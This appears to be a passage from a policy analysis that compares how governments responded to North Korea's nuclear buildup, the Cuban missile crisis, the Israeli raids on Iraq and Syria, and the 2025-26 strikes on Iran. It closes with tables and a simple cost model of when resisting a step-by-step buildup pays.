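Trump added threats of force. Before taking office he wrote that a North Korean missile able to reach the United States "won't happen!" but named no consequence if it did. Within a year Kim had tested two such missiles, and in August 2017 Trump threatened "fire and fury." North Korea tested its largest bomb in September and the Hwasong-15 missile later that autumn. Kim then declared his nuclear force complete and said he would move from testing to mass production.

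Kim met Trump in Singapore in June 2018. They signed a vague commitment to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump suspended the exercises. Fear of a strike or the cost of sanctions may have led Kim to negotiate. He may also have stopped testing because he had learned what he needed, which fits his own announcement.

At a second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium or enriched uranium in exchange for the lifting of the 2016 and 2017 sanctions on the civilian economy. Trump refused, and the two sides did not negotiate seriously over an alternative. The refusal was understandable, because Kim would have kept his finished weapons and the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. But the offer included the country's only known source of plutonium, and North Korea has since built a second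 enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

The summits' clearest result was a pause in testing. North Korea did not fire another intercontinental missile until March 2022, and it has not tested a nuclear device since 2017. The pause probably slowed work on new designs, but North Korea apparently kept producing bomb material throughout.

Russia had voted for the UN sanctions, but after it invaded Ukraine it came to depend on North Korean ammunition and later troops. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions for the Security Council. Eleven governments set up a replacement without a UN mandate. The sanctions remain in force, though the commander of American forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing space, nuclear and missile technology with the North. The veto explains little of the growth in enrichment, which was already under way. It more clearly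 weakened the detection of sanctions evasion, which the panel had documented.

### Why nobody can count the bombs

On 19 August 2026 Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. The next day South Korea's unification ministry cited a figure of 50 to 60 (Financial News, 2026), and the country's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The defence minister later said that his figures came from private research organisations (i24NEWS, *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads*).

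Researchers disagree about how many warheads North Korea has. Kristensen and Korda, who write for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that it had assembled about 60 by January 2026. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean research body, puts the number at 127 to 150. KIDA expects about 200 by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040 (Jung 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*).

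The table shows these alongside earlier estimates. RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, collected the estimates for 2018 and 2021. The Asia Business Daily's *US Nuclear Research Institute Estimates North Korea Has About 45 Nuclear Weapons* reported the 2022 estimate, and the 2024 estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024).

| Date | Who made the estimate | Number of weapons |
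|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | US intelligence, in a leaked assessment | Material for up to 60 |
| October 2018 | South Korea's unification ministry | 20 to 60 |
| 2021 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | At most 60 |
| June 2021 | RECNA | 40 |
| End of 2022 | Institute for Science and International Security | 35 to 65 |
| July 2024 | Federation of American Scientists | About 50, with material for up to 90 |
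| November 2025 | KIDA | 127 to 150 |
| January 2026 | SIPRI | About 60, with material for at least 90 |

The lower figures have less independent support than they appear to in the table. Kristensen and Korda are also among the researchers behind the federation's estimate, and South Korea's unification ministry was citing a Swedish organisation, evidently SIPRI. Part of the gap also comes from differing definitions. KIDA worked from the production of bomb material, so its figure is better compared with SIPRI's "at least 90" than with SIPRI's 60.

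The rest of the gap comes from uncertainty about uranium. Plutonium adds little, since the reactor's latest batch probably yielded 4 to 6 kilograms, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). That is roughly one bomb's worth. For uranium, observers must first guess how many centrifuges a building holds. The IAEA thinks the new plant at Yongbyon can hold up to 28 cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* estimates that Kangson's main hall has 3,936 machines in 24 cascades, or 164 in each. At that size, the new plant would hold about 4,600. VERTIC, a London group that specialises in verification, estimates more than 9,000, according to SAN's *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*. That would mean over 320 in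 each cascade. The IAEA could not confirm how many machines a cascade contains, how well they work or how much they run, Financial News (2026) reported.

Observers must then guess how much uranium goes into each bomb. VERTIC estimates that the country's plants can now make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). That is enough for six simple bombs at 60 kilograms each, or 15 at 25 kilograms, the benchmark inspectors use. The estimate assumes every plant makes bomb material. The cascades North Korea has shown look suited to enriching uranium for reactor fuel, though the country could enrich that uranium further for bombs.

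In 2023 VERTIC estimated that North Korea had made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* puts the total at between 1.8 and 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The range narrowed largely because North Korea published photographs of Kim touring two enrichment halls, so the best evidence came from a government that chose what to show and had reason to look strong. On VERTIC's figures, KIDA's estimate of 115 to 131 uranium weapons would mean 14 to 23 kilograms per weapon. An efficient design could work with that amount, so KIDA's estimate is possible, but it assumes that nearly all the uranium has gone into bombs.

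### New buildings in 2026

The buildings are much easier to follow. According to CSIS, satellite images showed construction of the new Yongbyon plant beginning in mid-December 2024, and the exterior was largely complete by early June 2025. That month the IAEA said publicly that it was watching a building there that resembled Kangson. On 3 June 2026, state media published pictures of Kim inside a new plant. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports Kim's claim that the country had more than doubled its capacity to make bomb material in five years.

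The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes an IAEA report dated 28 August. The agency compared the published pictures with satellite images taken during the two-storey building's construction and identified it as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. It also found signs that an annex built at Kangson in 2024 had been operating since January.

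Governments had responded to the June pictures with statements. An American diplomat told the agency's board that the United States was "gravely concerned". In September the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) condemned North Korea's activities and objected to Russian officials calling the country's disarmament a "closed issue". The agency's annual conference passed a resolution expressing "growing concern". Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called people who still hoped for denuclearisation "idiots", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

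In the middle of that month, builders began another extension, this time to Yongbyon's original enrichment plant. They had finished the outside by late October. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported that Trump was then in Asia and eager to meet Kim, who had not replied. On 18 November Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported the work and repeated that the expansion was a cause for serious concern.

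### The rising price of stopping it

In 1994 American planners had one main site to bomb, and the danger came from North Korea's conventional forces. After 2006 a war could also have involved nuclear weapons. Enrichment then spread the programme over several sites, and South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running. The missiles tested in 2017 put American cities at risk as well as Seoul. Since 2023 North Korea has tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which can be launched at shorter notice, leaving an attacker less time to destroy them on the ground. A 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if its leadership or command system is in danger, and an attempt to disarm it by force would almost certainly endanger them.

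The number of warheads matters a great deal to anyone planning such an attack. Suppose an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survived would be about 26% if there were 6 warheads and about 95% if there were 60, with three of the 60 surviving on average. The attacker's real odds would probably be worse, since nobody knows where all the warheads are.

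38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that South Korea's unwillingness to accept a war was the decisive reason the programme succeeded. In June 1994 President Kim Young-sam summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with Clinton not to attack, saying war would be a "sin before history and the Korean people". Roh Moo-hyun, president from 2003, wrote that he too had talked the Americans out of a strike. But 14 years after the crisis, Kim Young-sam told an American diplomat that a strike would have left everyone better off.

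His regret shows that South Korea had a choice, but it is weak evidence that he chose wrongly. When he expressed it, he knew that North Korea had the bomb, and he could imagine a strike that succeeded without starting a war. In 1994 he also had to consider that a strike might start one. 38 North acknowledges that the South was exposed to the North's guns, and that many South Koreans hoped to reunite with the North. No single later step in the North's buildup gave Seoul a better reason for war than it had in 1994, and each one made war more dangerous.

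### China's protection

China voted for the UN sanctions and did not want a nuclear North Korea, but it cared more about stability on its border. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang calls North Korea's path "sheltered pursuit", in which a state develops its bomb while a major power shields it from pressure for reasons of its own. Beijing feared that enough pressure to end the programme might also bring down the government, sending refugees into China and perhaps leaving an American ally next door. It could veto any sanctions it thought too dangerous, and until 2017 it did little to enforce those it had approved. Chinese trade also gave Pyongyang income and a way to obtain foreign components.

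The events of 2017 and 2018 partly support this account. China began enforcing sanctions more seriously in the summer of 2017, and in early 2018 Kim sought talks. He met Xi Jinping three times between March and June 2018, and enforcement then reportedly loosened. By the Hanoi summit, Kim had less reason to offer more than Yongbyon.

But China probably could not have ended the programme by withdrawing its protection. North Korea closed its own borders when the pandemic began in 2020, and its trade with China fell by more than 80% that year, a deeper cut than any foreign government had ever imposed. In January 2021 Kim announced a five-year plan for solid-fuel missiles, smaller nuclear weapons and a nuclear-powered submarine. Chinese pressure might have produced a better bargain, but a government willing to cut its own trade so severely would probably not have given up its bombs to get that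 trade back. Since 2022 it has also had Russia to turn to.

### Accepting and deterring

North Korea says it needs nuclear weapons because of America's "hostile policy", by which it means sanctions, criticism of its government, military exercises and nuclear threats. Under a 2013 law, the weapons are for deterring attack and retaliating against it. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed that the North disarm as Libya had, and Pyongyang objected that this meant surrender. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with American support overthrew and killed its leader. The bombing of Iran has strengthened North Korea's argument. Sydney Seiler, a former American envoy, told The New Statesman (2025) that "the easy conclusion" was that events had vindicated Kim.

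American intelligence agencies partly agree with this account. They judge that Kim sees the weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and has no intention of renouncing them. If survival is his main aim, he has a strong reason never to use them first, since doing so would probably get his government destroyed. The case for accepting and deterring a nuclear North Korea depends heavily on this reasoning. Attacking the country would risk war, and sanctions and offers have not persuaded Kim to disarm. Victor Cha, a former White House official, has called for managing the threat, according to 38 North. If disarmament were no longer the condition for talks, governments could bargain over tests, missile numbers or ways to prevent accidents. Since 2023 the United States has given South Korea a larger part in planning for nuclear deterrence, so allied policy already follows much of this advice.

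Some analysts instead think Kim wants the weapons to separate the United States from South Korea and eventually dominate the South. If so, he might use them for blackmail short of war. Governments also worry that other countries might follow the example of North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, broke its rules and left. The defence minister who gave the higher estimate said in the same session that South Korea could not officially recognise the North as a nuclear state. A former American intelligence official wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that the policy of "contain and deter" had already failed, and wanted Trump to bring Kim back to talks.

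Deterrence also has to keep working for as long as the weapons exist. If the chance of nuclear use in Korea were 1% a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39%. Deterrence is still the better choice now, because attacking a country with 60 or more warheads would probably lead to nuclear use at once. That does not mean it was right to let the programme reach this size.

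## Buildups that were watched and then attacked or blockaded: Cuba and Iran

In 1994 the United States prepared to bomb Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Governments have sometimes used force against other buildups. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to get Soviet nuclear missiles off the island. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants. Each of these actions interrupted a buildup, but not all of them left the attacker better off.

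### Cuba: a summer of shipments

In the summer of 1962, Soviet arms were reaching Cuba faster than ever before. American ships and planes photographed the Soviet ships on their way, and in early August President Kennedy's daily intelligence summary listed eleven that were probably carrying weapons. Photographs from late August showed anti-aircraft missiles and missile-carrying torpedo boats. Kennedy did nothing to stop the deliveries, although Republican senators were alleging that the Soviet Union was sending more dangerous weapons.

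On 4 September Kennedy publicly listed what the United States had found, including about 3,500 Soviet military technicians and boats carrying missiles with a range of 15 miles, according to Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*. He said there was no evidence of Soviet combat forces, Soviet bases or offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but warned: "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise." The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that officials had been debating what the United States should refuse to accept. A week later the Soviet government declared that its arms in Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes", and on 13 September Kennedy repeated his warning.

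Kennedy's warning came too late to deter the deployment. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided to send the missiles that spring, and the first of them landed four days after Kennedy's statement. Kennedy had warned against something he did not expect Moscow to do. American intelligence analysts did not expect it either, but the CIA's director, John McCone, did. On 20 September he cabled that a missile base would give the Soviets such a strong bargaining position that they "might take an unexpected risk" to get one, according to *Memorandum prepared by McCone*.

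Ten days earlier McCone's deputy had proposed new flights by the U-2 spy plane around Cuba's coast and over its eastern half. Other officials worried that the new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot one down, and for more than five weeks no U-2 crossed the western part of the island. On 14 October one did, and photographed missile sites near San Cristóbal. Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. On the White House tape of that evening's meeting, he says he should have declared in September that the United States didn't care. Because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would now be more dangerous.

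### What was different about the missiles

By 18 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, analysts had identified from photographs eight launchers and sixteen missiles with a range of 1,020 nautical miles, enough to reach Washington. Moscow could still argue that the missiles were defensive, because the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba the year before and was running a sabotage campaign there. But Kennedy had drawn his line at a kind of weapon that analysts could recognise in photographs, whatever its purpose, whereas Xi Jinping's promise not to "militarise" the Spratlys led to arguments over what the word covered.

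Kennedy's advisers also had a rough deadline, because once the missiles worked, an air strike might provoke the crews to launch any that it missed. That deadline had largely passed before Kennedy acted, since analysts warned on 18 October that the first missiles had to be treated as operational already. But the longer-range missiles had not yet arrived, and their fixed sites would not be ready until about December, so the advisers still had a few weeks in which waiting would visibly make things worse.

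Kennedy's military chiefs wanted air strikes, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. He chose a naval blockade, announced on 22 October and in effect from the 24th. The government called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war, and it won the backing of the Organization of American States before enforcing it. Whether there was any shooting now depended on what the Soviet ships did, and those carrying the longer-range missiles turned back.

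The blockade could not affect the missiles already in Cuba, and work on their sites continued rapidly, according to the CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16-28 1962*. The US Navy's history *Cordon Of Steel* credits naval power with letting the president succeed without war. Naval power did help, but Khrushchev also had to consider the air strikes and invasion that American forces were openly preparing, and the United States offered him something in return for removing the missiles.

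On 26 October Khrushchev asked for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first demand if the Soviets removed their weapons under inspection. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed within a few months if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so American planes and ships counted the missiles on the decks of departing freighters. Soviet bombers left as well, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November. The Jupiters were gone by the following April.

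Kennedy got what he had demanded, but partly by luck. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In a letter of 26 October, included in Temple University's collection of documents from the crisis, Castro urged Khrushchev to attack the United States if it invaded Cuba. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate at once. The Americans had also underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba. It had about 40,000 troops, several times the estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion force.

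### Iraq and Syria: attacks that met little retaliation

Israel's attacks in 1981 and 2007 were much less dangerous for Israel. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months, shared no border with Israel and did not retaliate. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that its intelligence service had identified only that year. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. He denied that the building had been a reactor, and Syrian crews cleared the site. Syria is not known to have tried to build another.

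Iraq tried again after the 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, but it also set off a new secret weapons programme. Before 1981 Iraq's leaders had been interested in a bomb but had not committed to building one. Afterwards they gave the project far more money and staff, and switched from a reactor that foreign technicians and inspectors visited to hidden enrichment plants. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

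Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more convincing, because Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium and Iraq would have had to cheat in front of French engineers or expel them. Still, nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

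### Iran: twenty years of published enrichment

Inspectors watched Iran's nuclear programme much more closely than they had watched Iraq's. The IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear work from 2002 to 2015 and reopened its inquiries in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). American intelligence agencies believe Iran had a weapons programme until late 2003 and then halted it. Iran continued to enrich uranium, which it said was for reactor fuel, and from 2006 the Security Council repeatedly ordered it to stop. The IAEA reported every few months how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level.

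In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to set a red line based on these measurements. At the United Nations he held up a drawing of a bomb and drew a line across it at the amount of uranium enriched to 20% that Iran would need for one weapon. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel, but continued to install centrifuges.

Negotiation did more. Under the 2015 agreement with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. It could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin), enriched to no more than 3.67%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the limits kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for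 one bomb, and that they were due to last at least ten years. The agreement was a response in the same sense as North Korea's freeze, but some of its limits would have begun to lapse in January 2026.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018. Iran stayed within it for another year and then abandoned its commitments step by step, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By February 2021 it had dropped all of them, including the extra inspections, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2022 Iran had the agency's extra cameras and monitoring equipment removed, and inspectors permanently lost track of how many centrifuges it was making.

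Enriching uranium to 60% brought Iran closer to weapon-grade material, which is about 90%, than it might seem. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are heavier atoms that a bomb-maker wants to remove. If all 7 are kept, reaching 5% means removing about 860 of the heavier atoms. Reaching 20% means removing another 105, reaching 60% another 23, and reaching 90% only about 4 more. In March 2022 an American official estimated that Iran would need as little as a week to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

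Protests did not slow the buildup, and at least one sped it up. After the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost fifty times what the 2015 agreement allowed. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60% and held about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the inspectors' benchmark of 25 kilograms each.

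Iran could make bomb material quickly, but nobody had shown that it was making a bomb. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon". To build one, it would still have had to turn enriched uranium gas into metal and make a device that would detonate properly, which American officials had estimated in 2022 would take about a year.

### The strikes of June 2025

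On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day Iran told the agency it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it the next day. Israel attacked on the morning of the 13th, bombing nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States attacked the underground plant at Fordow and the sites at Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. About thirty people had died in Israel and, by Iran's count, more than a thousand in Iran.

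The attacks wrecked Iran's enrichment industry. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in three plants, and the IAEA concluded from satellite images that the bombs had extensively damaged both plants at Natanz and probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, and a plant that could make uranium metal. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that nearly 22,000 centrifuges had been put out of action (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

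Trump said the programme had been "obliterated", while early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). These claims were partly about different things. Rebuilding the whole industry would take years, but American agencies estimated before the attacks that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and after them that it would need a year (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*).

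The uranium explains why the second figure changed so little. By a rough calculation, one group of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, less than 1% of the machines it had before the strikes, could turn 60% uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb in about three and a half weeks. If the 440.9 kilograms survived, Iran would need only a small hidden plant to enrich it, and would spend most of the year building the weapon itself.

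### Inspection after the bombs

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

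The agency could still study satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency therefore could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

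Grossi, the agency's head, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and mainly targeted missiles, drones and conventional forces, with less damage to nuclear sites. The IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes the effect on Iran's nuclear facilities as unclear, and the American estimate that Iran would need a year to build a bomb did not change.

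This time Iran's retaliation did far more harm. Iran attacked American bases across the region, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). After a ceasefire in April, the two governments signed a memorandum in June that called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting broke out again two weeks after the agreement was announced. When the memorandum's 60-day deadline expired in mid-August, there was no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun.

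The table compares what outsiders knew just before the first attack with what they knew in late 2026.

| | Just before 13 June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | More than 20,000 centrifuges installed in three plants | American and Iranian officials say that none is taking place |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kilograms, nearly all of it verified | Unaccounted for; the IAEA thinks much of it is in the Isfahan tunnels |
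| Inspectors' last visits to the three plants | 27 May, 10 June and 11 June | None since the attacks |
| American estimate of the time to a weapon | Nine months | One year, as of May |
| Negotiations | A sixth round of talks due on 15 June | Stalled over the uranium |

In the three months before the IAEA's November meeting, its only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says that its uranium lies under rubble and that it has no plan to dig it out. It also refuses to send the uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). By 21 November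 the talks had stalled on this question, and mediators were warning that fighting might resume (webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

### Were the attacks on Iran lawful, and did they help?

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Neither Israel nor the United States had that authorisation, and both claimed self-defence. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun steps to turn it into weapons. Critics reply that self-defence against a future attack requires the attack to be imminent. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that Iran was an urgent risk but not an imminent threat, because it had been close to a bomb for more than a year and nobody had presented evidence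 that it had decided to build one. The association also calls the February 2026 attack illegal. Grossi cited resolutions in which the IAEA's members declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law. Israel would dispute the word "peaceful", and has some grounds to, because Iran has a record of undeclared nuclear work.

The critics have the better legal argument, at least on the public evidence. If being able to build a bomb within a year counted as an imminent attack, many countries with advanced nuclear industries would be lawful targets.

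It is harder to judge whether the attacks reduced the danger. In their favour, Iran has apparently not enriched any uranium since June 2025, and before that it was adding to its 60% stock every month. Inspection had not stopped this, and protests had made it worse. The attackers could also argue that the limits in the 2015 deal would soon have begun to expire. But the deal had held until the United States left it, and both rounds of strikes came while Iran was negotiating. Britain's foreign secretary told parliament in 2025 that strikes "cannot destroy the knowledge" Iran had acquired, according to Westminster Brief.

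The attacks also left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's 60% uranium, the material that mattered most. Before 13 June 2025 they would probably have noticed within days or weeks if Iran had begun turning it into bomb material at a declared plant. Now a small hidden plant might go unnoticed, and Iranian leaders have a stronger motive to build one. Braut-Hegghammer found this pattern in Iraq, although there is no public evidence that Iran is following it. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme deeply before the strikes, and Iran's new leaders may be too afraid of it to try.

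In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States and its European allies replied that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. Both statements may be true. Inspectors' reports would reassure Iran's enemies if the uranium were still buried, but the reports would also give those enemies targets.

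## Why watching led to action in some cases and not in others

Close monitoring evidently does not determine whether anyone acts. Inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and other countries negotiated one agreement over its nuclear programme and carried out two rounds of bombing. Researchers used satellite images to track Vietnam's artificial islands about as closely as China's, but China left Vietnam's islands alone.

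Inaction has at least seven common explanations. Governments may see a buildup too late, or doubt what it is for. Each step may be too small to fight over. Every available action may be worse than the loss it would prevent. Leaders may have other aims that acting would endanger. Several governments may be able to act while none is obliged to. Or the stakes may be low enough that accepting the buildup is sensible.

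The table shows whether each condition held for the government best placed to act. That government is the United States in most rows, Vietnam for the oil rig, Israel for the raids on Iraq and Syria, and China for Vietnam's islands. The first five buildups went ahead. The other seven met a response, or at least resistance or a specific warning. A good explanation of inaction would have "yes" in the first five rows and "no" in the rest. The entries are judgements, and others might disagree with several of them.

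| Case | Outcome | Seen late | Purpose in doubt | Small steps | No bearable action | Competing aims | Nobody obliged | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Spratly islands, 2013–16 | Finished | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antelope Reef, 2025–26 | Island made, runway begun | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam's islands, 2021–26 | Still growing | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Partly |
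| North Korea, 2002–06 | First test | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| North Korea since 2006 | Arsenal | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | Freeze | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | Blockade, missiles withdrawn | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Iraq 1981, Syria 2007 | Reactors bombed | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
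| Oil rig, 2014 | Harassed, left early | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2016 | Warning, no island | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Iran to 2015 | Agreement | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Iran, 2018–25 | Plants bombed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

### Lateness, doubt and shared responsibility

Lateness does little to explain why governments acted on some buildups and not others. None of the first five buildups stayed hidden until it was finished. Some of the missiles in Cuba were probably ready for use when Kennedy announced the blockade, whereas China had built only a quarter of its new land in the Spratlys by the start of 2015 and still was not stopped. Hanoi first protested publicly over Antelope Reef after the island had reached full size, but by then the dredging had been in the news for more than two months.

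Doubt about a programme's purpose does not explain the difference well either. The doubts were clearest about Iran's programme and Iraq's reactor, yet Israel bombed both. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody stopped it. Doubt had more effect on how much support the attackers got afterwards than on whether they attacked.

The idea that shared responsibility leads to inaction fits China's buildup in the Spratlys well. *Contests of Initiative* (Kuo, 2020) traces China's success at sea to two conditions. China has "escalation dominance", meaning it can defeat its neighbours at several levels of force, from coastguard cutters to warships. Its neighbours are also divided, so it can isolate them one at a time. But China had the same dominance over Vietnam in 2014, when Vietnam resisted anyway, and after 2021, when China did not use it to stop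 Vietnam's own buildup. China was the only strong rival claimant to Vietnam's reefs, so it had no other government to wait for. Divided responsibility is therefore not necessary for inaction, but in every case where someone used ships or bombs, a government treated the buildup as its own problem.

### A stake of 100, lost in ten steps

Suppose a defender holds something worth 100, a rival takes it in ten steps of 10, and the defender would lose 30 by stopping any one step. A defender who judges each step alone never accepts a loss of 30 to prevent a loss of 10.

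Now suppose stopping one step ends the whole campaign. A defender who resists at the first step then loses 30 in all. Waiting until the fourth step raises the loss to 60, because three slices have already gone, and waiting until the seventh raises it to 90. By the eighth step only 30 is left, no more than the defender would lose by resisting. If the defender is sure the rival wants everything, the best time to resist is the first step.

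This depends on one act of resistance having a lasting effect. If the rival simply tries again, the defender loses 30 each time, or 300 in all, to protect 100. A single act is worthwhile only if it saves more than three slices. Vietnam's resistance to the oil rig may have done so, since on later visits the rig stayed on the Chinese side of the line midway between the two coasts.

Resistance can also fail. Suppose a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one but saves nothing. The next table shows the chance of success needed for resistance to break even, first with a constant cost of 30 and then with a cost that grows by 10 at each step.

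| Step | Still to save | Chance needed, steady cost | Chance needed, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 90 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 80 | 38% | 63% |
| 4 | 70 | 43% | 86% |
| 5 | 60 | 50% | Not worthwhile |
| 6 | 50 | 60% | Not worthwhile |
| 7 | 40 | 75% | Not worthwhile |
| 8 | 30 | 100% | Not worthwhile |
| 9 | 20 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 10 | 10 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

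With an even chance of success, the defender should be willing to resist at any of the first four steps if the danger of resisting stays the same, but only at the first two if it rises. North Korea's nuclear programme and China's artificial islands in the Spratlys both seem to fit the second case, since each became more dangerous to interfere with as it grew.

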